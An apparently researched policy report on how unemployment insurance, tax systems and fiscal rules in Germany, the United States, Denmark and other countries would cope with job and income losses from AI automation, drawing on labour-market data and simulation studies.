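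Raising the contribution rate from 2.6 to 3.1 percent would close the present gap and cost the clerk and her employer €9 a month each. The governing coalition wants to keep the rate stable, so the Treasury lends the money instead. In November it agreed to lend another €5.05 billion, according to *Bund zahlt fünf Milliarden Euro mehr für BA* (2026). The agency's head, Andrea Nahles, wants the government to forgive the debt or pay a grant by 2028, as *BA fordert milliardenschweren Darlehenserlass vom Bund* (2026) reports.

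Treasuries have covered such shortfalls for decades, including during long periods of mass unemployment in some countries. Germans need not fear that the agency will refuse a valid claim because its account is empty. If the shortfall were five or ten times larger, paying claims would depend on whether the federal government could keep lending.

### The debt brake

Germany's constitutional "debt brake" limits the federal government's structural borrowing, meaning borrowing that the state of the economy doesn't explain, to 0.35 percent of GDP, or €15.2 billion this year. The €42 billion deficit from the earlier example would be almost three times that amount.

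The debt brake does allow extra borrowing in a downturn, and this year's budget uses an allowance of €15.6 billion. But the allowance depends on how far output has fallen below its normal level. If firms replaced their payroll clerks with AI and produced more than before, the economy would not be in a downturn by this measure. The government could then have to support millions more people without being allowed to borrow more. Like the inversion argument, the debt brake distinguishes between temporary and permanent losses, and it allows this extra borrowing only for temporary ones.

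Germany can get around the limit in several ways. Loans to social insurance funds can stay outside it, as the Bundesbank notes in the case of the health and long-term care funds, but forgiving the employment agency's loans would burden the budget correspondingly. Parliament can also suspend the limit in an emergency if it adopts a repayment plan. It did so during the pandemic and the energy crisis, and the government still owes €324.7 billion from those years, slightly more than one year of the 10-million-claimant scenario would cost. The government now plans to start repaying in 2033. It is far from clear whether judges would accept a decade-long loss of jobs as an emergency.

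The remaining option is to change the constitution or create a special fund, which takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Schuster-Johnson and Sigl-Glöckner (2025), in *Zero fiscal space*, warn that the present rule will leave no other room in the budget. Germany has done this before, for defence and infrastructure, and the federal government planned a total deficit of €191 billion for 2026. The country still has the best possible credit rating. So Germany could afford to support many more unemployed people for several years, but it would need a political agreement first. The budget is already under pressure. In July the finance minister had to draw on reserves because planned savings had not materialised, above all at the employment agency, according to n-tv's *Klingbeil plant höhere Neuverschuldung als angedacht* (2026).

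### American trust funds

Each American state keeps the payroll taxes that pay for its regular unemployment benefits in an account in a federal trust fund. The federal government recommends that states save enough in good years to pay a year of benefits at the level of past recessions, but many save less. When its account is empty, a state borrows from the federal government and keeps paying benefits. If it hasn't repaid the loan after about two years, its employers start to lose part of their federal tax credit, so their payroll taxes go up.

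An unemployment fund with a narrow tax base can run short even without job losses from AI. California began borrowing to pay unemployment benefits in 2020 and still owed around $20 billion in 2025, years after most pandemic claims had ended. The main reason is that it taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay. An employer at the top rate of 6.2 percent therefore pays $434 a year for an office administrator who earns $60,000. If she drew the maximum benefit of $450 a week for 26 weeks, she would receive $11,700, about what her employer would pay in 27 years.

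Other states tax a larger part of each salary and raise that amount every year as wages rise, which keeps their funds more solvent. California could do the same. The federal loans protect its claimants, but they also let the state postpone fixing its fund, and the eventual tax increase falls on employers who may be deciding whether to hire.

### Whether growth would pay for it

Another reply is that AI would make the economy richer. If the clerk's firm saves her salary, somebody receives that money, and the state can tax it.

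The clerk's wage and her employer's contributions cost the firm about €4,360 a month. If the AI system that replaces her costs €360, profits rise by €4,000. The state collects about €780 of that at the average EU tax rate on capital income, which is slightly below 20 percent. But it loses nearly €2,000 in taxes and contributions and pays her a benefit of €1,440, which leaves it about €2,600 a month worse off. If she soon finds a similar job, the state gets her taxes back, stops paying the benefit and keeps the tax on the extra profit. Growth therefore helps much more when displaced people find other work.

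*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models how automation would affect public finances in the European Union, where governments tax labour at about 37 percent. In its main scenario, capital takes over another 5 percent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 percent in public services. The economy grows by 12 percent, but tax revenue grows more slowly because a larger share of income goes to lightly taxed capital. The deficit grows by 0.87 percent of value added if spending on health care, education and other services keeps up with what people want, but shrinks by 1.54 percent if governments hold the amount of services constant.

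Growth could thus pay for existing services with money left over, but voters in a richer country would probably want better hospitals. In a middle case, public services grow by 7.3 percent and the deficit stays the same. The result also varies with each country's taxes. The deficit increases more than three times as much in Slovakia, which taxes labour far more heavily than capital, as in Luxembourg, where the two rates are close.

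The model assumes that everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work, so it has no unemployment and no increase in benefit claims. It also assumes that spending on cash transfers keeps pace with the economy. If benefits rose only with prices or wages, the savings would be large enough to offset the higher deficit. Pensioners and unemployed people would then bear the fiscal cost of the shift to capital, because their incomes would fall relative to everyone else's.

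*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, includes the cost of displaced workers in its simulations of an average OECD country under six scenarios. Over ten years, total tax revenue is roughly flat in the most favourable scenario and 15 percent lower in the least favourable. With fairly modest support for people who lose their jobs, the net loss reaches as much as 28 percent. The paper presents these results as illustrations, and the gloomier ones depend heavily on how many people never find work again.

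Both studies find that foreign ownership makes the shortfall worse. If the clerk's firm paid its €4,000 saving to an American AI company as a licence fee, Germany might collect almost nothing on it. Bastani and colleagues find that when foreigners finance all the additional capital, the deficit grows even if public services stay constant. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Britain and argues for a levy on AI profits that companies book abroad. The United States, where many of these companies are based, has less reason to worry about losing revenue this way.

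### Taxing consumption and then AI

If wages shrink as a share of the economy, a welfare state could tax something else. The most systematic proposal comes from Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They start from the most that a tax on labour can raise as a share of output:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly people change their working hours when their pay after tax changes. If ε is 0.5 and labour receives 60 percent of income, the most revenue that any tax rate can raise is 46 percent of output. When labour receives 20 percent, that maximum falls to 18 percent. Output might be much larger by then, so the revenue could still buy a lot, but governments would need other sources for revenue to grow as fast as output.

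Taxing capital instead is hard because corporate tax rules let firms deduct the falling value of their equipment and the interest on their debts, which together come close to exempting the ordinary return on an investment. If the deductions are generous, a government can end up subsidising a data centre that a company builds with borrowed money. So when income moves from a payroll clerk to the owner of a server, much of it may leave the tax base, even if the official corporate tax rate is fairly high. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly keep this exemption, because taxing ordinary returns discourages investment, but they would heavily tax exceptional profits, such as those from a monopoly, where officials can identify them.

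Their main answer is a tax on consumption, which doesn't penalise saving. A shareholder who lives on AI profits would pay it when she spends them, wherever they came from. They estimate that replacing all current American taxes would require a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent. They would also tax AI services sold to consumers, but not those sold to businesses. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, so they would not need an entirely new system. But a higher tax on groceries would hurt people living on benefits, so part of the revenue would have to go to them.

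Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest nearly everything they earn. Little of that money would be spent on consumption, so governments would have to tax the capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking too much now leaves less for later. In their simplest model, the best tax rate depends on how impatient people are and is around 4 percent a year. None of this is necessary if AI removes a tenth of jobs, but the first step, relying less on taxing wages, would already help.

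### Danish taxes and German contributions

Denmark already finances unemployment benefits differently. Members of its unemployment funds pay a fixed monthly fee, and the state covers most of the cost from general taxation, including the extra cost when unemployment rises. The break-even formula doesn't apply because there is no separate fund of wage contributions that could run out. General taxation includes corporate tax and a 25 percent value-added tax, so people who live on profits also help pay for the benefits.

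However, a large loss of jobs would hurt Denmark too, because about half of its tax revenue comes from personal income tax, most of it on earnings. Its larger advantage may be its low public debt, which is around 30 percent of GDP, less than half of Germany's. Danish law also limits the structural deficit to 1 percent of GDP, a looser limit than Germany's.

Germany could move toward the Danish system by paying the agency a permanent grant from taxes, as Anja Piel, the deputy chair of its board, has demanded. It could also charge contributions on rents and dividends. The government's economic advisers, the Sachverständigenrat Wirtschaft, oppose such contributions for insurance that replaces wages (*Sozialversicherungen unter Reformdruck*, 2026). Their position is reasonable, because a landlord who loses his job keeps his rents, so he would get no benefit for the contributions he paid on them.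 A grant avoids this problem because paying taxes doesn't entitle anyone to a particular benefit.

### Figures that would settle the dispute

The most useful comparison is between GDP and the wages on which people pay contributions. If the German economy grew for two or three years while these wages lagged well behind and benefit spending stayed high, the deficits would no longer be cyclical. The Bundesbank's view would be correct if the agency's deficit shrank as hiring recovered. In August the agency expected its annual deficit to fall to €2.7 billion by 2030.

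Governments would also need to know how much tax they collect on the profits AI creates, and how much of those profits goes abroad. Ordinary accounts don't show these amounts separately. In *Social Reforms in the AI Transformation*, Küsters and Kullas propose "AI satellite accounts", extra tables alongside the national accounts, to measure this kind of change. They would also require a review of social insurance financing whenever the wage share fell below a set threshold.

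They expect AI to slow hiring before it causes many dismissals, which would make the early signs easy to miss. A graduate whom nobody hires usually can't claim from the agency, so its spending doesn't change. Her missing contributions would show up first in the pension and health funds, which charge far higher contributions than the agency does. But these and Germany's other social funds already expect a combined shortfall of more than €50 billion in 2027, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so the loss of contributions from a few hundred thousand graduates would be hard to detect.

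## Who would lose work first, how fast, and whether benefits would reach them

The yearly cost of supporting displaced workers depends heavily on how fast AI displaces them. Whether they receive benefits depends on how they lose their income, because unemployment insurance and short-time work schemes pay only people who were already employed.

### The American labour market in late 2026

U.S. data, which are among the most detailed, show no wave of layoffs. The unemployment rate fell to 4 percent in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). New claims for unemployment insurance fell to 181,000 in the last week of that month, the fewest since 1969. An economist quoted in ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) warned that figures from around Thanksgiving are hard to trust, but the four-week average was also low,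 at 194,000.

It is still a bad time to look for a job. Payrolls fell by 6,000 from October to November, and the labour force shrank by 178,000, which helps explain why unemployment fell without job growth. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which people with jobs are fairly safe but people without one can search for a long time.

American employers cited AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026, 160 percent more than a year earlier, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). These made up about a fifth of all announced cuts, but were fewer than the number of people who filed for unemployment insurance in one quiet week in November.

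Nobody verifies the reasons employers give for job cuts, and some of the cuts are years away. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld 2026) found that total job cuts from all causes were 41 percent lower than a year earlier, although more than half of that drop came from the government cutting fewer jobs than in 2025.

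Surveys of firms and workers also show little effect on total employment. When the Census Bureau asked businesses last winter how AI had changed their headcount over the previous six months, 95.7 percent reported no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. If AI were causing most of the rise, one would expect a larger increase among the most exposed workers.

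### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most worrying evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

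If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have 110 young workers for every 100 it had in 2022. It has 89, a shortfall of 19 percent. Data up to July 2025 showed a shortfall of 15 percent.

Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The gap appears mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where people use it as an aid.

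Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused all this. The pattern remains when they leave out technology firms and account for remote work and interest rates. But it weakens when they account for education, and is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used government data to check whether the decline is unusual. By the end of 2025, employment of young workers in exposed industries was about 16 percent lower than trends among older workers and in other industries would predict. The same calculation gives a gap of about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and 18 percent for the 2008–09 recession. Exposed industries also lost older workers in those recessions, but this time their employment of older workers has held up. A household survey gives a gap of about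 12 percent, which nearly disappears when Meng and Chen combine the data differently.

Other research points to other causes. A study described by Brookings found that job postings in exposed occupations had begun to fall before ChatGPT appeared. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a skills mismatch. In Denmark, researchers with data on which workplaces had adopted AI found no decline among early-career workers that they could attribute to it.

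AI has probably contributed to the decline in younger workers' employment in the United States, though nobody can yet say how much. An economic slowdown alone doesn't easily explain why firms kept older staff in the same occupations, or why the decline is worst where AI automates the work.

### Forecasts of pace

Serious forecasts range from a shock within a few years to changes that take decades. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The same year, Goldman Sachs estimated that 6 to 7 percent of American workers would lose their jobs to AI over about a decade, and that this would raise unemployment by roughly half a percentage point while they moved to other work.

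The economist Daron Acemoglu was more sceptical in 2024, when he calculated that firms would profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years. He relied on estimates of what models could do in 2023, and models can now do much more. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect firms to take decades to reorganise around AI, as factories did with electricity. Better models don't refute this argument as easily. Tabarrok's figures give it some support, since only about 18 percent of American businesses were using AI for anything in late 2025.

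Europe might change even more slowly. One researcher told Schaefer that hiring and firing take longer there and that unions can delay a crisis. A slower change would give governments time, but young people would also wait longer for job openings.

If AI eliminated a tenth of the roughly 160 million American jobs and everyone who lost one filed for unemployment insurance, there would be about 16 million claims.

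| Time taken | Extra claims a week | Total, with today's 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 31,000 | 231,000 |
| Two years | 154,000 | 354,000 |
| Six months | 615,000 | 815,000 |

In the worst week of the financial crisis, workers filed about 665,000 unemployment claims. If the losses took two years, state offices would have fewer claims to process than in 2009, and the harder problem would come later, when people used up their benefits without finding work. If the losses took six months, the offices would face more claims than in 2009, though far fewer than the 6.6 million filed in the worst week of 2020.

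It is therefore reasonable to think that ordinary systems can cope with a change that takes a decade, provided that displaced people find other jobs. The absence of an AI layoff wave in 2026 is only weak evidence for this view. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs considers the wave delayed and expects hiring and firing to stay low for one more year. Anthropic says it can't forecast with confidence what AI will be able to do even a few years from now, and proposes separate policies for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent and worse.

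### Which losses activate a benefit

Employers can respond to AI by dismissing staff, stopping hiring or cutting pay, and clients can stop sending work to freelancers. Any of these can cost someone most of their income, but they trigger very different benefits.

| What happens | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Mass dismissal | Unemployment insurance | Wages during the notice period, then unemployment insurance |
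| Hiring freeze | Usually nothing for people who have never worked | Minimum income benefit, if the household is poor enough |
| Lower pay for the same hours | Usually nothing from unemployment insurance | Minimum income benefit can top up very low wages |
| Fewer freelance orders | Usually nothing | Minimum income benefit, or insurance for the few who joined voluntarily |

Most proposals assume mass dismissals, which are what rich countries are best prepared for. The payroll data so far suggest something closer to a hiring freeze, which triggers much less welfare support. A freeze does less harm to people who already have jobs, and it reduces employment more slowly because firms have to wait for people to leave. But the people it harms are hard to identify, because a firm doesn't know who would have got a job it never advertised.

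Falling pay is even harder to notice. A designer whose hourly rate drops by a third still counts as employed, and neither short-time work nor American work sharing will help her, because she has lost no hours. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find little sign so far that base pay is falling, but their figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of some technology workers' income.

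### Why American claims have stayed low

American unemployment rose from 3.4 percent in April 2023 to about 4.5 percent in late 2025, before falling back to 4 percent. New claims for unemployment benefits barely changed, and a chart in *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) shows the four-week average mostly between 200,000 and 240,000 since the start of 2022.

The main reason is that people usually file a claim after being dismissed, and few were dismissed. Unemployment rose largely because people without jobs took longer to find one. Someone who searches for eight months instead of three is counted as unemployed for five more months but still files only one new claim.

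Many of the unemployed were also ineligible for benefits. In 2025 roughly two fifths of the unemployed were looking for their first job or returning to the labour force, and about another tenth had quit. Few of these people could have claimed successfully.

In a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, about three quarters of unemployed people who had worked in the previous year had not applied for unemployment benefits since their last job. Their most common reason was that they thought they weren't eligible. Some were certainly right, but if a worker misunderstands the rules and never files a claim, the state has no chance to correct the mistake.

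States also refuse some applicants. The labour economist Kathryn Edwards points out that a worker effectively needs her former employer's permission to collect benefits, because the employer has to confirm that she was not at fault for losing her job. An employer has some reason to object, since successful claims can raise its payroll tax. The government waived the confirmation requirement during the pandemic.

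As a result, only about three in ten unemployed Americans receive regular unemployment insurance in a typical recent year. The low number of claims is good evidence that employers aren't dismissing many people, but it doesn't mean the unemployed are getting help. It is unknown whether workers exposed to AI claim benefits more or less often than others. California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* describes a study of that question, but the study has no results yet.

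### A graduate who is never hired

A 23-year-old who finishes an accounting degree and can't find a job gets no unemployment insurance in the United States if she had no earnings in the base period. If she worked part-time as a student, she might qualify, but the benefit would be a fraction of what she earned in that job.

A German graduate could be worse off, because she could have worked throughout her degree without building up any right to unemployment benefits. Students who work up to about twenty hours a week during term are exempt from unemployment insurance. She can apply for the minimum income benefit, but if she is under 25 and lives with her parents, their income counts too. In Britain, she could claim Universal Credit without a work record, though at a lower rate if she is under 25.

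Denmark is the main exception because it treats finishing a degree much like losing a job. A graduate who joins an unemployment fund within two weeks of finishing a course of at least eighteen months can usually draw reduced benefits for up to a year. For the United States, Anthropic suggests monthly payments to people entering the workforce who can document a long job search, but only once unemployment reaches about 10 percent. A hiring freeze could leave many graduates without work long before unemployment gets that high.

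### A freelance translator

Freelancers were among the first to lose work to language models. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the freelance platform Upwork and found that in the months after ChatGPT came out, people in the most affected kinds of work, mainly writing, got 2 percent fewer jobs and earned 5 percent less. These early losses were small, but they came quickly because clients can stop sending work without notice.

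Independent contractors in the United States, such as freelance translators, pay no unemployment contributions and ordinarily get no benefits. About 11.9 million Americans, or 7 percent of all workers, were independent contractors in their main job in 2023. Congress extended unemployment benefits to them only during the pandemic.

In Germany, a freelance translator can join unemployment insurance voluntarily for roughly €100 a month, but only if she applies within three months of becoming self-employed and, usually, was insured as an employee before that. A translator who has been self-employed for fifteen years and is now worried about AI can't join. The deadline protects the fund from people who would join only when they expected to claim, but it also excludes people who couldn't have foreseen the risk when they started.

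France pays some self-employed people about €800 a month for six months. To qualify, a translator must give up a business that is no longer viable, and her income must have fallen by at least 30 percent. The benefit suits a sudden collapse better than a slow decline, because a translator who loses a client every few months but keeps working for the rest does not qualify.

### A highly paid programmer

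State unemployment insurance covers about 95 percent of American jobs, but California's maximum benefit would replace only 13 percent of the salary of a programmer earning $180,000 a year. Six months of benefits would total less than one month of that salary.

A German programmer earning €150,000 a year would do better, but Germany has a ceiling too. In 2026 the insurance counts only the first €8,450 of monthly pay, which leaves out about a third of his €12,500.

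Many people like him don't need help for the first six months. Manning and colleagues found that most highly exposed American workers are in occupations whose members are well placed to find other work. A programmer often gets severance pay as well. The cap starts to matter if his next job is a year away or pays half as much. A programmer on an H-1B visa, which ties foreign professionals to an employer, has a more urgent problem than money. He generally has 60 days to find a new employer, change status or leave the country, and often can't claim unemployment insurance in the meantime.

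### A call-centre worker in Manila or Bengaluru

Call centres and similar outsourcing firms employ nearly two million people in the Philippines, mostly serving foreign companies. Suppose one of their agents earns ₱30,000 a month and loses her job after four years because an AI system now answers the calls.

Philippine law requires an employer who dismisses staff after installing "labor-saving devices" to pay them at least one month's wages for each year of service, so she should get ₱120,000. The state's unemployment benefit is much smaller. It pays half her insured salary for two months, at most about ₱20,000 in total, and only if she has made at least 36 monthly contributions. She can't claim it again for three years.

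Severance pay therefore protects her far better than insurance, as long as the firm dismisses her and has the money to pay. But call centres often lose 30 percent or more of their staff in a year, so a firm could shrink by almost a third in that time just by not replacing workers who leave, and it would owe nobody severance pay.

An agent earning ₹30,000 a month in Bengaluru has less protection. India's Employees' State Insurance has offered unemployment benefits under temporary or narrow schemes, but has long restricted membership to people earning up to ₹21,000 a month. Her employer owes her 15 days' pay for each year of service, or about two months' pay after four years. Under a labour code that took effect in November 2025, the employer must also pay 15 days' wages into a fund for retraining dismissed workers. After that, she can withdraw her retirement savings or rely on her family.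 She can't use India's guarantee of some paid work, which covers rural households.

Neither government can count on AI to pay for something better, because most of the savings from automating a call centre that serves foreign companies would go abroad.

### Countries with little unemployment protection

Most of the world's workers have no unemployment insurance. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimates that only about one in six unemployed people worldwide receives any unemployment benefit. Only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection, even counting pensions and child benefits. The ILO puts that share at 86 percent in high-income countries and below 10 percent in low-income ones.

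Poorer countries are also less exposed, which offsets some of this. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging economies and 26 percent in low-income countries, where more people farm or sell goods on the street. But the exposed jobs in poorer countries tend to be among the best. A call-centre agent in Manila may support her parents and pay a younger brother's school fees, so several people would lose income if she lost her job.

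### Data that would show a rapid shock

Several of the most quoted figures fluctuate too much to give governments a reliable warning. The number of announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI jumped from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), job postings in the most exposed occupations trailed those in the least exposed by 40 percent in July and 29 percent in September.

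New unemployment claims are better for detecting mass dismissals, because they are published weekly and cover the whole country. Claims that stayed above 300,000 a week for two months while the economy kept growing would be hard to explain as an ordinary recession. States could make the figures much more useful by publishing claims by occupation, because a recession usually hits construction and manufacturing hard, while an AI shock should first produce claims from accountants, programmers and customer service agents.

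Detecting a hiring freeze requires different data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated monthly, tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. The clearest sign of escalation would be the employment gap spreading to workers in their thirties and forties, or firms starting to dismiss people instead of just hiring fewer. SIEPR compares unemployment in the most and least exposed occupations. If unemployment began to rise clearly faster in the most exposed ones, the best evidence against a large AI effect would no longer hold.

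Falling pay and lost freelance work would take longest to appear in the data, because payroll data miss the self-employed and annual tax returns arrive a year late. Anthropic recommends watching wages, underemployment, participation in the labour force and labour's share of national income alongside unemployment. Participation is especially important because a graduate who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed, so a severe hiring freeze could continue while the unemployment rate fell.

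## How much of a lost income existing rules replace in different countries

If employers dismissed people in large numbers, existing tax and benefit rules would offset part of the lost income without new legislation. *How resilient are EU welfare systems to unemployment shocks* (Bornukova and Riera Mallol, 2026) estimates that part at about 44 percent for the EU, ranging from 17 percent in Bulgaria to 61 percent in Belgium. Most of this offset is tax that people no longer owe, so the unemployed receive much less money than these figures suggest.

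When the payroll clerk in Bremen loses her job, her market income falls by €3,600 a month. Her disposable income falls by only €960, from €2,400 in take-home pay to €1,440 in benefit. Her income stabilisation coefficient is therefore:

1 − (960 ÷ 3,600) = 0.73

Adding up what the state absorbs gives the same answer. She stops paying €1,200 in tax and contributions, which is 33 percent of the lost wage, and her benefit replaces another 40 percent.

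A year later her insurance runs out, and her partner's salary disqualifies her from the minimum income benefit. She gets nothing from the state, but her coefficient is still 0.33 because she doesn't owe the €1,200. A country without any unemployment benefits could have a fairly high coefficient if it taxed wages heavily enough.

### How researchers simulate a shock

Researchers calculate the coefficient for a whole country with a computer model of its tax and benefit rules. The European Commission maintains one, EUROMOD, for all 27 member states. It uses survey data on real households, including their wages, other income and children. It calculates each household's disposable income from the tax it owes and the benefits the rules allow. The researchers then reduce market income, apply the same rules again and compare the totals.

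How much of a lost income existing rules replace depends a lot on whose income is lost. *The Extent and Composition of Automatic Stabilization in EU Countries* (Coady, De Poli and colleagues, 2023) simulates a 5 percent cut in everyone's market income under the rules of 2019. The EU's tax and benefit systems absorb 41.3 percent of the loss. Income tax accounts for 29.3 percentage points of that, social contributions for 10.2 and benefits for only 1.8, since nobody loses a job in this scenario. The simulation is a poor model of mass dismissals but a reasonable one of AI pushing down pay, and it shows that benefits offer very little protection against lower pay.

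Researchers commonly simulate dismissals in two ways. The simpler method gives more weight to the people in the survey who are already unemployed, as if the country had more of them. When Coady and colleagues did this, unemployment benefits absorbed 11 percent of the resulting income loss across the EU. The share was 31 percent in Finland and below 1 percent in Romania, Poland and Croatia, where the survey contained few people who received such benefits.

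The other way is to take people who have jobs, set their wages to zero and estimate what they could claim based on their work history. This suits an AI shock better because an accountant with fifteen years of contributions, for example, would usually qualify for more than the typical person who is already out of work.

### Where the 44 percent comes from

Bornukova and Riera Mallol simulated unemployment shocks of different sizes and found that the share of lost market income offset by taxes and benefits hardly changed with the size of the shock. Taxes and contributions provided about 70 percent of this stabilisation and benefits about 30 percent. For every €100 of market income lost, households therefore pay roughly €31 less in taxes and contributions, receive roughly €13 in benefits and bear the other €56.

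But only €69 of that €100 was take-home pay. Benefits replace €13 of the €69, or about 19 percent, compared with 60 percent for the clerk. The average is so much lower presumably because it includes people who never qualified for insurance, people whose benefits ran out and people who earned far more than the benefit cap.

Heavy taxes on wages help explain why Belgium comes first. In 2025, taxes and contributions in Belgium made up 52.5 percent of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage, the highest share in the OECD's *Effective tax rates on labour income in 2025*. Bulgaria has a flat income tax of 10 percent, so a Bulgarian who loses a job saves little tax.

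A Bulgarian with a good insurance record can still keep much of their income after losing a job. Voronoi's *Ranking Unemployment Benefits Across the OECD* (2024), a chart based on OECD data, puts the share of earlier income kept after a year out of work at 77 percent in Bulgaria, almost the same as in Belgium and Denmark (78 percent each). This is plausible because the benefit is 60 percent of gross pay and untaxed, or about 77 percent of net pay. Bulgaria can have one of the highest replacement rates in Europe and the lowest coefficient in the EU because the replacement rate describes a worker who qualifies for a full year of benefits, while the coefficient covers everyone who loses income.

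Governments can also raise the coefficient without helping anyone who is out of work. Romania shifted much of the burden of social contributions from employers to employees, so workers now pay larger contributions, which stop when they lose their jobs. In the study by Coady and colleagues, contributions alone absorbed 34 percent of the income loss in Romania in 2019, and the country's coefficient rose to around the EU average, although benefits had hardly changed. Hungary's coefficient fell considerably in the same decade because the government introduced a flat income tax.

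For these reasons, the benefit part of the coefficient better indicates how people would cope. Bornukova and Riera Mallol likewise consider countries to be most vulnerable where benefits provide minimal support.

### Rich and poor households

The coefficient is about the same for rich and poor households, but benefits absorb more of the loss than income tax does for the poorest, and the order is reversed for the richest. After the 5 percent cut in income, Coady and colleagues found a coefficient of 41.8 percent in the poorest fifth of households and 42.5 percent in the richest. Benefits absorbed about 16 percent of the loss in the poorest fifth and 0.1 percent in the richest, while income tax absorbed 12.5 percent in the poorest and 34.8 percent in the richest. Bornukova and Riera Mallol found the same reversal when people lose their jobs.

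A cleaner and a programmer can therefore have the same coefficient, even though the cleaner gets some money to spend and the programmer gets little more than a lower tax bill.

The average coefficient in the EU has hardly changed since 2014, but unemployment benefits now contribute less to it, and social assistance and housing benefits contribute more. This shift hurts dismissed workers whose partners have jobs, but it may help graduates who have never worked. The newer mix is therefore somewhat better suited to a hiring freeze and worse suited to a wave of dismissals.

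### The United States

*Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl 2012) is the standard comparison with Europe. Taxes and benefits absorbed 38 percent of the loss in the EU and 32 percent in the United States when everyone's income fell by the same proportion, and 47 and 34 percent when people lost their jobs instead. Europe's advantage therefore lies mostly in its support for people without work.

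*The safety net and job loss* (East and Simon, 2024) uses records of what Americans actually received after losing their jobs between 1996 and 2013. Cash and similar benefits replaced 32 percent of their lost income over two years, and 97 percent of that money came from unemployment insurance. Two years after the job loss, the benefits still replaced 28 percent, largely because Congress had extended unemployment insurance during the Great Recession.

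Many of the people East and Simon followed found new jobs within the two years, which reduced the loss that benefits had to replace. In simulations, researchers usually set how long a worker stays unemployed. America's 32 percent and Europe's 13 percent are therefore not directly comparable, and the difference doesn't show that America is more generous.

Jesse Rothstein and Robert Valletta found that a job loss in the United States cut household income by about half and that unemployment benefits made up about half of the loss. When the benefits expired, income dropped by another 13 percent and other programmes replaced very little of that drop, according to Equitable Growth's *The importance of unemployment benefits for protecting against income drops*. The OECD lists five countries where a single person who has exhausted unemployment insurance gets less than 20 percent of median household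 income in social assistance and housing support: the United States, Canada, Hungary, Portugal and Slovakia.

Findings differ on whether poor Americans fare worse than others after losing a job. An earlier version of East and Simon's *How Well Insured are Job Losers* concluded that the neediest workers had less protection than middle and higher earners. The published version found that the safety net generally does more for poorer people but leaves important gaps for some disadvantaged groups.

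The American government has usually compensated for weak automatic support by passing new measures. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Automatic Stabilizers*, estimate that automatic support added about $450 billion to federal deficits in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, far less than the stimulus Congress passed.

### The ranking by type of welfare state

Dolls and Lay provide the most useful ranking of country groups for a sudden shock. In their harshest scenario, unemployment rises by five percentage points in the first month and stays there for two years. Taxes and benefits absorb 57 percent of the lost income in the Nordic countries and 56 percent in the continental ones, but only 36 percent in post-socialist countries and 35 percent in liberal ones.

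Existing rules replace an average of 43 percent of lost income across all the countries. The average is 52 percent in a milder scenario in which unemployment rises by one point for one year, mainly because fewer people use up their insurance than in the longer shock. Minimum income benefits do little to fill the gap, absorbing only about 3 percent of the loss. If the jobs never came back, the average would presumably keep falling after the second year.

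The ranking of individual countries is less certain than the ranking of the groups. Bornukova and Riera Mallol put Bulgaria last in the EU, while EconPol reports that Poland has the weakest protection, at 29 percent. EconPol's estimates for France range from 38 to 73 percent depending on the crisis, compared with only 53 to 63 percent for Germany. A single figure for France, or a ranking that relied on it, could therefore be badly wrong about a particular shock.

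### Why Europe absorbed 73 percent in 2020

During the pandemic, the share of lost income that EU countries offset was much higher than any of these averages. Christl, De Poli and colleagues (2021) estimated in *The cushioning effect of fiscal policy in the EU during the COVID-19 pandemic* that taxes and benefits absorbed about 73 percent of the market income households lost in 2020. Short-time work and similar payments to employees and the self-employed accounted for 35 percentage points of this, and lower taxes and contributions accounted for 28.

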